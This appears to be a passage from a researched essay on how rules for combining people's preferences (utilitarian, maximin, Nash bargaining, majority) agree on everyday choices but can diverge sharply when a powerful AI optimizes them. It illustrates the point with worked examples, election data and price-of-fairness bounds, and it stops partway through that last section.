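# Why reasonable rules for combining people's preferences diverge when a powerful AI optimizes them

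## The four rules and the argument about them

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting methods in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow put the subject in mathematical terms in the 1950s. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists now work on it.

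Combining preferences matters for AI because developers train their systems on the judgments of many people, who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method assumes that all the choices reflect one true standard. When people's standards differ, fitting one reward model to all their choices still combines their preferences, but opaquely, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want developers to choose the method of combination deliberately. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation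 Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, are less hopeful that social choice can avoid moral argument, because they consider picking the procedure a moral decision in itself.

How much the choice of rule matters may depend on how powerful the AI is. Several reasonable rules for combining preferences lead to much the same choices in everyday matters. But according to one argument, a sufficiently powerful AI would produce wildly different outcomes depending on which rule it followed, so picking the wrong one would be a disaster.

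### What a rule takes in and what it returns

An aggregation rule takes in the preferences of everyone in a group and returns one ranking of the options, or one choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function, in effect a table that pairs every possible combination of votes with a decision. Three voters and two options already allow 6,561 such tables, counting a tie as a possible decision. Most are silly, but many sensible ones remain, and they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules elect different winners from the same ballots. A Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places, recounts, and elects A. Ranked pairs compares options by head-to-head majorities, discards the narrowest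 majority when they form a cycle, and elects B.

Voting rules like these need only rankings, but other rules need a utility for each person, which is a number measuring how good an outcome is for that person or how well it satisfies their preferences. Whether one person's numbers mean the same as another's is a hard problem, but the definitions below assume they do wherever a rule requires it.

Once people have utilities, one can describe any option by a list of numbers, one per person. The feasible set is all the lists the decision-maker could bring about. For two people, it is a region on a graph with one person's utility along each axis. The mathematician John Nash drew it this way in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which set out a theory of fair bargains. Resources, technology and physical law fix the region's edge. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and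 Hooker, 2020) treats the decision-maker's whole task as taking a formula that scores every list of utilities and looking for the feasible list with the highest score. That list is the rule's optimum.

### Four ways to choose

Four rules matter most for the argument. In the table, uᵢ is the utility of person i, n is the number of people, and dᵢ is what person i gets if there is no agreement.

| Rule | What it chooses |
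|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ |
| Maximin | the largest minimum, min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) |
| Nash bargaining | the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where nobody falls below dᵢ |
| Majority | x over y, if more people have uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) than have uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) |

The utilitarian rule counts a point of utility the same no matter who receives it. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person, and a refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on up. Economists adapted maximin somewhat freely from the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that Rawls's principle concerns "primary goods", the things any rational person would want, rather than utilities. Rawls also meant it for the design of a society's institutions.

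The Nash rule measures each person's gain from the disagreement point, the list of the dᵢ, and multiplies the gains together. If one person gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule selects an outcome in which everyone gains whenever one is available.

Majority rule has a strong claim when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and responds positively when someone changes sides. With three options it can fail to name a winner, as Condorcet saw. If a third of the voters rank x over y over z, a third y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. This problem disappears if the options lie on one line, as tax rates do, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The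 median voter's favourite then wins, because the median voter and everyone who favours a higher rate form a majority against any lower rate, and the median voter and everyone who favours a lower rate form a majority against any higher one.

Nash's paper contains a small barter problem that shows how the rules work on the same numbers. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each of them puts a value on every item, and no money changes hands. The swap with the largest product of gains has Bill keep only the box and Jack keep only the hat; Bill comes out 12 points ahead and Jack 5. Nash did not treat Bill's points and Jack's as comparable. If one does, and applies the utilitarian and leximin rules to the gains, leaving lotteries aside, the results are these:

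| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (the most even of several ties) | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Nash bargaining | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Leximin | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |

The three rules differ here only in who gets the ball and the toy. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so a rule that adds up points leaves it with Bill, while the Nash rule gives it to Jack because he has gained less. Leximin also gives Jack the ball but lets him keep the toy, which leaves Bill with 4 fewer points and Jack with 1 more. Majority rule doesn't help much, because both men prefer any of these swaps to no trade but split one to one between any two of them.

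### Three of the rules on one scale

The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules belong to a single family, which *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces to work by Mo and Walrand in 2000. For positive utilities, the family scores an outcome as

F(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

F(u) = Σ log uᵢ, for α = 1

where Σ means the sum over everyone. The number α measures inequality aversion. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum, so it gives the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 it is a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes exactly as the product does, so it gives the Nash rule as long as one counts utility from the disagreement point. As α grows without limit, the lowest utility comes to dominate the score and the formula approaches maximin.

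One can read α as an exchange rate. Suppose one person has utility 100 and another has 10. For a small gain to the poorer person, the formula allows the richer one to lose up to (100/10)^α times as much: the same amount at α = 0, ten times as much at α = 1, and a hundred times as much at α = 2. In the barter problem, α = ½ still selects the swap that gives Bill 14 and Jack 4. Both α = 1 and α = 2 select Nash's bargain, and by α = 3 the formula selects leximin's 8 and 6. Chen and Hooker complain that α has no obvious meaning outside the formula, which leaves a planner little basis for choosing its value. The complaint is fair, but the scale is still useful for comparing the rules because it places them on a continuum, with other defensible rules in between.

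No value of α reproduces majority rule, because every rule on that continuum takes account of how much people gain or lose. To compare x with y, the utilitarian rule adds up the differences uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y), while majority rule adds up only their signs, +1 for each person who prefers x and −1 for each who prefers y. If 51 people would gain one point each from a proposal and 49 would lose a hundred each, the proposal passes under majority rule.

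### What makes an optimizer strong

A town council choosing among three draft budgets has few options, and each would change residents' lives only modestly. A strong optimizer has a much larger feasible set, because it can do things nobody could do before, and it searches well enough to get close to the optimum of whatever rule it follows. Both differences are needed for the rules to diverge widely. Even a perfect search through the three budgets would lead to only a modest change, and a vast feasible set makes little difference to someone who considers only the most familiar options.

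An AI could be strong in both respects, and current training methods already show signs of the mismatch this creates. Conitzer and colleagues say that in most training from human feedback, people choose among a small, explicit set of answers, although one could treat every possible answer as an option. People therefore express preferences over a few cases, and the system then acts on a far wider range.

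### From basketball players to moral systems

The worry about what happens in that wider range began with a remark about statistics in *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), a post on the forum LessWrong. Lewis asked why the best basketball players are tall but not the tallest people, and why the tennis players with the fastest serves are good but not the best. He answered that when a correlation is imperfect, other causes also matter, and at the extremes they decide who comes first.

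The toy model in *Why the tails come apart* makes wealth depend equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which vary independently. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The ten are probably about average in conscientiousness, so their scores on the two traits add up to about four. There is a good chance that one of the 500 is also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which gives that person a total of five and more wealth than the ten. On a scatter plot of wealth against intelligence, the points fill an ellipse whose highest point is different from its rightmost point.

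Lewis considered this a modest result. With a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above the mean on one measure will on average be two above it on the other, which is still exceptional. If only height is known, the taller of two basketball candidates is still the better bet.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018) applies the idea to ethics, starting with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives, but Latin American countries rank highest when surveys ask about positive emotion. People learn the word "happy" from clear cases in which all such measures agree, so they can have slightly different concepts of happiness for years without noticing. Alexander thinks moral systems are similar. Utilitarians and religious believers both say that people should give to charity and not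 steal from the poor. But in his examples, taking utilitarianism to its limit means filling the universe with drugged, blissful rats, while taking the religious view to its limit means having everyone sing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes.

Alexander compares this divergence to the Bay Area's rail map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can take any line because they all follow the same route. Past West Oakland, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander uses this comparison because he doubts that Lewis's ellipse is adequate. People with the strongest grip still have strong arms, but a believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable, not just second best. Hoffman (2018) replied in *Moral differences in mediocristan* that the two visions look strikingly alike once the decorative details are removed.

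Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applied the argument to differences between people. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) starts from "extremal Goodhart", a version of the observation that a good proxy for a goal tends to become a bad one when someone optimizes hard for it. Among familiar options, a person's true goals and a slightly mistaken version of them may be correlated. An extreme optimizer searches much harder through a much larger space, where the correlation can break, so that the best outcome by the mistaken version is no better by the true one than an outcome picked at random. People in AI safety usually make this argument about machines with slightly wrong goals, and Carlsmith asks what stops it from applying to two human beings. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have similar outlooks and even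 keep similar company, yet with unlimited power the former would aim for a universe full of bliss and the latter for an empty one. Carlsmith does not conclude that humans are as alien to one another as a misaligned AI would be, and he grants that the argument does not yet explain when and why the correlation fails.

### The argument applied to aggregation rules

Restated for rules that combine people's preferences, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

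1. On ordinary choices, the reasonable aggregation rules mostly agree.
2. Under strong optimization, their optima lie far apart.
3. Each rule's optimum is terrible, or nearly worthless, by the standards of the other rules.

Therefore, giving a strong optimizer the wrong aggregation rule is a catastrophe.

Lewis wrote about measured traits, Alexander about moral systems, and Carlsmith about what individual agents value. None of them applied the point to aggregation rules, and that extension could fail because the rules have more in common than rival moralities do. A utilitarian and a believer may disagree about what is good for anybody, whereas the four rules all start from the same people's preferences and differ only in how they combine them. If everyone prefers one feasible outcome to another, majority rule, the utilitarian rule and leximin all rank that outcome higher, and so does the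 Nash rule when both outcomes leave everyone better off than no agreement would. Rival moralities have no similar constraint in common.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Lewis's ellipse already supports a version of the first two, since the measures agree over most of the range but have different top scorers. But his top scorers do well on both measures, and if aggregation rules behave in the same way, the wrong rule yields an outcome that the right rule would rank only a little below its top outcome. For the result to be catastrophic, the rules have to diverge widely, as the lines do beyond West Oakland.

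## Why the rules agree on ordinary choices

The rules agree on most ordinary choices, and much of that agreement is mathematical. The simplest case is an option that everyone prefers. But almost every real policy makes somebody worse off, so unanimity can't explain much of the agreement.

### More in total, and more evenly spread

A weaker condition, Lorenz dominance, covers many more cases. For each option, we list people from worst off to best off and keep a running total of their utilities. One option Lorenz-dominates another if its running total is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. The condition is named after Max Lorenz, who in 1905 drew a similar curve to show how a country's wealth is distributed, using shares of the total instead of amounts.

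Suppose a reform would change three people's utilities as follows:

| | Utilities | Running totals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2, 5, 11 | 2, 7, 18 | 110 |
| Reform | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 20 | 240 |

The best-off person loses a point of utility, so not everyone prefers the reform. But if we add up the utilities from lowest to highest, the reform has the higher running total at every step. Maximin selects the reform because the first total is the lowest utility. The utilitarian rule also selects it because the last total is the sum of all the utilities.

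Every other value of α gives the same answer. The reform is equivalent to moving one point from the best-off person to the worst-off, then giving one new point each to the worst-off and the middle person. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one raises the score at any α above 0, as long as it doesn't leave the poorer person ahead. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum, which a transfer doesn't change. A new point raises the score at every α. Steps of these two kinds, plus swaps of who holds which position, lead from any option to any other that Lorenz-dominates it. The Nash rule agrees as long as everyone has the same disagreement point, which here is zero.

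Majority rule is the exception, because it can reject a reform that raises every running total. If three people have 2, 10 and 11 points, and a reform would give them 8, 9 and 10, the running totals rise from 2, 12 and 23 to 8, 17 and 27. But two people each lose a point, and together they can vote the reform down.

### Small changes from a fairly equal start

Often one option has the larger total and the other spreads it more evenly, so neither Lorenz-dominates. The rules can still agree if inequality is low. To see by how much they differ, it helps to convert each score in the α family into an equally distributed equivalent: the utility that would produce the same score if everybody had it. With n people,

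E = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

E is the mean at α = 0 and approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1. Ranking options by E gives the same order as ranking them by the score, but E is in units of utility.

Now write each person's utility as uᵢ = μ(1 + εᵢ), where μ is the mean and εᵢ is that person's proportional distance from it. The εᵢ average zero, and their squares average σ²/μ², where σ² is the variance. When the εᵢ are small,

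(1 + εᵢ)^(1−α) ≈ 1 + (1−α)εᵢ − α(1−α)εᵢ²/2

Averaging over everyone removes the middle term and leaves 1 − α(1−α)σ²/(2μ²). Taking the power 1/(1−α) divides the small correction by (1−α), and multiplying by μ gives

E ≈ μ − ασ²/(2μ)

The rules in the family all start from the same mean and differ only in how much they subtract for inequality. The subtraction depends on the square of the spread, so it is tiny when the spread is small. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the Nash rule subtracts half a percent of the mean.

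Take two options for three people. Option X gives them 90, 100 and 110. Option Y gives them 89, 102 and 115, which is a larger total but less equal. The exact equivalents are:

| Rule | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 100 | 102 |
| Nash (α = 1) | 99.67 | 101.44 |
| α = 2 | 99.33 | 100.89 |
| Maximin | 90 | 89 |

The approximation is within a hundredth of a point of the exact values for α = 1 and α = 2. Y scores higher than X for every α up to about 10.6, and X scores higher only above that. Y also wins a majority vote, two to one. The approximation does not extend to maximin, because the gap between the mean and the lowest utility grows with the spread rather than its square.

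The Nash row uses a disagreement point of zero, meaning that everyone would have zero utility without an agreement. If everyone would instead have 88, the gains are 2, 12 and 22 under X and 1, 14 and 27 under Y. The products of these gains are 528 and 378, so the Nash rule selects X. People can have nearly equal utilities and still gain very unequally from a deal, so low inequality makes the Nash rule agree with the other rules only when the disagreement point is well below the utilities people end up with.

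### When the majority agrees with the sum

Majority rule needs a separate explanation because it ignores how much people gain or lose. Given two options, the utilitarian rule selects the first if people's mean gain from choosing it over the second is positive, and majority rule selects it if the median gain is positive. The two rules therefore agree whenever the mean and the median have the same sign.

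The median of any list lies within one standard deviation of its mean. Pivato (2014) points out in *Condorcet Meets Bentham* that this guarantees agreement whenever the average gain exceeds the standard deviation of the gains. The earlier example in which 51 people gain one point and 49 lose a hundred falls just outside the guarantee, because the average loss is about 48.5 and the standard deviation is about 50.5.

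Pivato also proves that agreement becomes almost certain in a large population if each voter's utilities are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one. For seven options, 10,000 voters and some illustrative constants, the probability of agreement is at least 97.5%. Similar results hold in models that place voters and policies in a space and let a voter's utility from a policy fall with the distance between them. These models all lack skew. If most people gain a little from a policy and a few lose a great deal, the mean and the median differ.

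Pivato calls the condition for agreement mild. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, disputes this and shows that, with no restriction on people's utilities, a vote cannot be used to tell which of two policies has the larger sum. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone now has 0.7. A proposal that would give 60% of people 1 and the rest 0 wins the vote but lowers the average to 0.6. In Manski's analysis, a planner who knows the current average and the vote share, but not how much people would gain or lose, minimizes the largest possible mistake by adopting a proposal only when its vote share exceeds the current average utility. At an average of 0.7, a proposal would need more than 70% of the vote. Manski is right that the agreement depends on facts about the population, and a simple majority is a poorer guide to the sum when people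 already have a lot to lose.

Turnout can partly correct for majority rule's failure to count how much each person has at stake. People with more at stake are more likely to vote, and *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that when voting is voluntary and takes effort, majority rule gives the utilitarian result in large elections. An AI that learned everyone's preferences without any effort from them would lose this correction.

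### How often the rules agree in practice

Researchers have tested voting rules on thousands of real ballots. Much of this work looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. When one exists, methods based on head-to-head majorities all select it, and most other methods usually do too. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how often one exists:

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
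|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked ballots | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) likewise finds a Condorcet winner in over 99% of its real and simulated elections. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) finds that instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner in only 1.1% of the American elections it studies, and that five versions of the Borda count elect the same candidate in 384 of 421. But the rules disagreed in the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, where Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, instant runoff elected Bob Kiss, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head.

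This agreement is weaker in the internet polls. The American elections averaged about 17,000 voters per candidate, while the polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged fewer than seven ballots per option. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) reports the same weakness in elections with 30 voters and 15 candidates, built from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities and universities. 86% of these elections had a Condorcet winner, and any two of the five voting rules compared chose the same winner between 74% and 96% of the time. Without a Condorcet winner, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules but one. The city rankings, in which each "voter" is a different measure of the quality of life, had a Condorcet winner only 37% of the time. Boehmer and Schaar conclude that voting rules give much the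 same results only when there is a Condorcet winner or many voters per candidate. A strong optimizer would have far more options than there are people, so these data are least informative about the case that matters most for this report.

Ballots also record only rankings, so they can't show whether the winner had the largest sum of utilities or the highest minimum. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, approach that question by simulating elections with 100 voters and 20 options. They judge voting rules by the same family of welfare measures as the α scale, from the sum through the product to the minimum, and look for the points a rule should award to each place on a ballot to do best by each measure. When voters' utilities are independent, the best points vary a great deal with the measure, and no standard rule does well by every measure. For high inequality aversion, the best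 rule comes close to giving a point to every option except the voter's last choice. But when voters and options are scattered evenly through a cube and people prefer options near them, the Borda count comes close to the best possible result by every measure. Shared structure in people's preferences thus seems to matter more for agreement than the choice of welfare measure. However, the simulations compare average welfare, not how often the sum and the minimum favour the same option.

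In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) counted how often the sum and the product disagree. They converted existing datasets into lists of groups, options and utilities. The two rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine project (0.7%) and in 1,521 of 98,694 everyday moral dilemmas from Value Kaleidoscope (1.5%). Disagreement rose to 17% in made-up scenarios with utilities drawn at random between 1 and 101. The researchers regard all these figures as rough, because the results depend heavily on how one turns judgments into numbers. Still, the pattern fits the approximation above, since random draws from such a wide range often give one group many times as much utility as another.

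### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Moore and colleagues then asked people to judge cases in which the two rules disagree. The participants, all adults in the United States, imagined advising a local health department. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals, each of which would shorten waiting times or journeys, lower costs or lengthen lives by a stated amount for each group. The participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal saves the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another saves each of them $51. The first has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product.

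Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which the area of the bars represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which the volume of a box represented the product, or both. Each condition produced 216 responses to cases in which the rules disagreed, and guessing would match either rule a third of the time. With the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, 165 responses (76%) matched the product's choice and 26 (12%) matched the sum's. With no chart, the product's lead was smaller, at 116 to 37. Participants also preferred the product's choice to those of maximin and a sum with a penalty for inequality.

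The result without charts is less reliable. When the sum and the product both favoured the same proposal, people chose it in only 42% of responses without a chart, compared with 73% with the area chart, so many probably struggled with the arithmetic. The wording may also have affected the results, because people asked for the best *compromise* might well look for a proposal that gives every group something. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they favour the product in general.

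The researchers gave the same problems to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of how to calculate the sum, the product, both or neither. GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler set of scenarios, when both rules selected the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Smaller models' choices were closer to chance throughout. A conference abstract of the work, *Perceptions of Compromise* by Moore, Levine and Choi (2024), mentions only that people and capable models both prefer the product. The fuller results suggest that GPT-4 could share this preference without judging compromises the way people do.

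### Agreement by selection

Aggregation rules agree on familiar cases partly because of how people choose them, not just because of the mathematics. Alexander suggests that moral systems agree on such cases because people fitted them all to the same examples, and the same is true of aggregation rules. Moore and colleagues describe the usual method in philosophy, in which a writer thinks of a case where one rule gives an unappealing answer and offers it as a reason to prefer another. Eventually, only the rules that do well on the cases people think of still have defenders. For example, nobody advocates maximizing the utility of the best-off person. Armstrong and Mattei include that rule in their study for completeness, and remark that it largely represents unfairness.

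Todd and Volić's design of BallotRank, a voting method based on Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, is a small example of this process. They dropped an early version because it sometimes failed to elect the Condorcet winner. The final version elected the Condorcet winner in all 18,345 elections and polls that had one. They then compared it with three established methods on the 16 political elections that had none. The established methods agreed with one another apart from ties, but BallotRank chose the same winner as they did in only six. Its perfect record where a Condorcet winner existed did not reveal this disagreement, because Todd and Volić had used electing Condorcet winners as the standard for choosing it.

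Selection weakens the first premise as evidence about unfamiliar choices, but some of the agreement does not depend on it. A Lorenz-dominating option scores higher at every value of α, however strange it is, and the small-inequality approximation works for any choice in which utilities are close together. Where neither condition holds, the rules' long record of agreement on everyday cases is little reason to expect them to agree.

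### Ordinary choices that already divide the rules

The conditions sometimes fail even when no AI is involved, as in triage. Suppose a surgeon has time either to raise one very sick patient's utility from 10 to 15, or to raise three moderately sick patients from 50 to 60 each. The utilitarian rule, majority rule and the Nash rule (counting from zero) all favour the three. Under the Nash rule, treating the three multiplies the product of utilities by 1.73, while treating the sickest patient multiplies it by 1.5. Maximin and the formula at α = 2 favour the sickest patient.

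The rules divide differently on disability policy. Manski notes that health economists commonly score a year of life from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. A hospital might be able to save only one of two 30-year-olds, who would then live ten more years. One has always been in perfect health, and the other has a lifelong disability that the scale scores at 0.7 a year. Saving the healthy patient leaves lifetime totals of 40 and 21, while saving the disabled patient leaves 30 and 28. Under the utilitarian rule, the hospital saves the healthy patient, 61 to 58, so a disabled person's survival counts for less. Under maximin, it saves the disabled patient. The Nash product, again counting from zero, is 840 either way, because each patient would add a third to their lifetime total so far.

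The rules can differ widely even on a question that voters face regularly, such as how much to tax income. Economists often model a flat income tax whose revenue is shared equally among everyone. They assume that people earn less as the tax rises, and a middling estimate is that earnings fall by 0.25% for each 1% cut in the share of income that people keep. Around 2010, the median American earner made about 70% of the mean and, in this model, would want a tax rate of 55%. The utilitarian rule gives 61% if utility rises with the logarithm of after-tax income. Maximin gives 80%, because the worst-off person earns nothing and wants the rate that raises the most revenue. If earnings respond twice as strongly to taxes, the median earner's preferred rate falls to 38% and the maximin rate to 67%.

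## How strong optimization separates the rules' best outcomes

In the tax example, the rules' best outcomes differ because a government can't move money to the worst-off without shrinking the total. They differ far more when some people turn resources into welfare much more effectively than others.

### A hundred units for three people

Suppose a decision-maker has 100 units of a resource to divide among three people. A gains 10 points of utility from each unit, while B and C gain only 1. A point means the same for everyone, and without an agreement all three would have zero. The rules lead to these outcomes, rounded to the nearest point:

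| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 333 | 33 | 33 | 400 | 33 |
| Maximin | 48 | 48 | 48 | 143 | 48 |
| Majority (B and C) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule gives A everything because A gets ten times as much utility from each unit. The Nash rule gives each person a third of the units, whatever the conversion rates are. Giving one more unit to someone who has 20 multiplies the product of utilities by 1.05, whether a unit is worth one point or ten, so the product is largest when everyone has the same number of units. Maximin equalizes utilities, so A receives fewer than 5 units and B and C nearly 48 each. Under majority rule, B and C can outvote A and split everything between them, but A could then break up that majority by offering one of them more, and so on in a cycle.

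In Nash's barter problem, the leximin swap had 78% of the largest sum of gains. Here the maximin outcome has only 14%, and the utilitarian outcome leaves two of the three people with nothing. The Nash outcome does better by the other rules' standards, with 40% of the largest sum and a worst-off person who gets 70% of the highest possible minimum.

### Where each rule touches the feasible set

On a graph with three axes, one for each person's utility, the outcomes that use up all 100 units form a flat triangle with corners at 1,000 for A, 100 for B and 100 for C. Each rule except majority rule has contours, which are surfaces joining outcomes with equal scores, like the lines on a map that join places of equal height. A rule's optimum is where its highest-scoring contour that touches the triangle meets it.

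The contours of the sum are flat and tilt equally towards all three axes. The triangle tilts differently, so the last contour touches it only at a corner, where A has everything. The contours of the product are curved and never reach an outcome where someone has zero. The last one touches the triangle at its centre. A contour of the minimum is shaped like the corner of a room, with its point on the line where all three utilities are equal. The last one touches the triangle where that line crosses it. Majority rule has no contours because it only compares options in pairs. B and C vote for the midpoint of the edge opposite A's corner.

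The rules with other values of α have their optima between these points. At an optimum, moving a tiny amount of the resource from B to A must leave the score unchanged. The move gives A ten times as many points as it takes from B, but the formula weights an extra point for a person with utility u by u^(−α). Setting 10 × u_A^(−α) equal to u_B^(−α) gives

u_A / u_B = 10^(1/α)

and the outcomes are:

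| α | A | B and C (each) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| ½ | 833 | 8 | 850 |
| 1 (Nash) | 333 | 33 | 400 |
| 2 | 137 | 43 | 223 |
| ∞ (maximin) | 48 | 48 | 143 |

Going from α = ½ to α = 1 changed only who got the ball in the barter problem, but here it takes half of all the resources away from A. So two people who both consider themselves moderately averse to inequality could disagree sharply about how to allocate these 100 units.

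### Why more resources alone do not widen the gap

If the resources double to 200 units, the utilitarian outcome becomes (2,000, 0, 0), the Nash outcome (667, 67, 67) and the maximin outcome (95, 95, 95). Every number doubles, so the ratios between the outcomes stay the same. B and C's majority outcome also doubles if they still split the units evenly.

This happens because multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor doesn't change how each rule ranks outcomes. If we multiply three people's utilities by k, their sum and minimum grow by a factor of k and their product by k³, so the same outcome still scores highest. This also holds for every other value of α. For the Nash rule, the disagreement point must be zero or grow by the same factor.

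The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible sum that a decision-maker gives up by choosing another rule's optimum. In this example, it is 60% for the Nash rule and 86% for maximin. These percentages stay the same however many resources there are, because the gap in points grows in proportion to the largest possible sum.

A better search can still separate the rules, because a decision-maker who considers only a few plans may well choose the same one under every rule. Once the search finds the optima, though, the relative gap depends only on the shape of the feasible set. The argument's second premise, that strong optimization drives the optima far apart, therefore holds only if the AI's abilities make the feasible set more lopsided, and having a lot of resources is not enough to do that.

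### What makes the feasible set more lopsided

The most direct way to separate the rules' best outcomes is to make the conversion rates more unequal. If A gained 1,000 points from each unit instead of 10, the largest possible sum would be 100,000. Maximin would give all three people 50 points each, and its price of fairness would rise from 86% to 99.85%. The Nash rule's price of fairness would rise only from 60% to just under 67%, because the rule always gives A a third of the units, and A produces at least a third of the largest possible sum with them. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a being like A a "utility monster" and used it as an objection to utilitarianism.

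Maximin also produces extreme results when one person gains unusually little from resources. Suppose a fourth person, D, gains only a hundredth of a point from each unit. To equalize utilities, a decision-maker following maximin has to give D 98 of the 100 units, and all four people end up with just under one point. The sum of utilities falls from 143 to less than 4. The Nash rule gives D a quarter of the units, which are worth a quarter of a point to D. The utilitarian rule still gives everything to A, who gains unusually much from each unit.

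Diminishing returns make the set less lopsided. If A's utility were 10 times the square root of the units received, and B's and C's just the square root, the outcomes would be:

| Rule | A | B | C | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Nash bargaining | 58 | 6 | 6 | 31% |
| Maximin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 79% |

Maximizing the sum no longer leaves B and C with nothing, because their first units produce more utility than A's last ones. Doubling the resources would again leave the ratios unchanged, since it would multiply everyone's utility by √2. The weaker the diminishing returns, the closer the outcomes come to those in the original example.

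A larger population changes the price of fairness only if its composition changes. With a hundred people like A and two hundred like B and C, the price of fairness stays at 60% for the Nash rule and 86% for maximin. With one person like A and ninety-nine like B, it rises to 89% for the Nash rule and 90% for maximin. In a larger group, the people who convert resources well can be a smaller share of the total.

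An AI might also be able to create people. Suppose it divides the 100 units among n new people, each of whom gets 10 times the square root of their share. Each then has 100/√n points, and together they have 100√n:

| Number of people | Utility of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

The sum grows without limit as the lives get worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Maximin selects the first row, because every additional person lowers the minimum. The Nash rule gives no clear answer, because it's hard to say what disagreement point to use for someone who would otherwise never exist. Unlike in the original example, the outcomes here can separate without limit, as long as the optimizer can keep adding people. Alexander thinks utilitarianism works well as long as creating and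 destroying people is hard. Once it becomes easy, he argues, one version of utilitarianism favours as many births as possible and another favours none. Both seem awful to him.

If an optimizer could alter people's preferences, it could also change their conversion rates. Raising B's and C's rates to 10 would allow maximin to give everyone 333 points. The rules would no longer conflict, because any division would produce the same total. But the utilitarian rule gives no reason to make this change, since the total is 1,000 with or without it. It favours raising A's rate further, or raising someone else's above A's, which makes the set more lopsided. Maximin favours changing whoever is worst off. Satisfying preferences that the optimizer had installed would count as welfare under either rule.

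### How large the loss can be

The examples so far use made-up conversion rates, so they can't show how bad the gap between rules can get in general. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), proved upper limits that hold for a wide class of feasible sets. They make these assumptions:

- Nobody's utility falls below zero, and the best that each person could get is the same for everyone, say 1.
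- The set is bounded and includes its own edge, so every rule has an optimum.
- The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two feasible outcomes. Lotteries can guarantee this if one counts expected utilities.

With n people, the price of fairness is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash rule (from zero)

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

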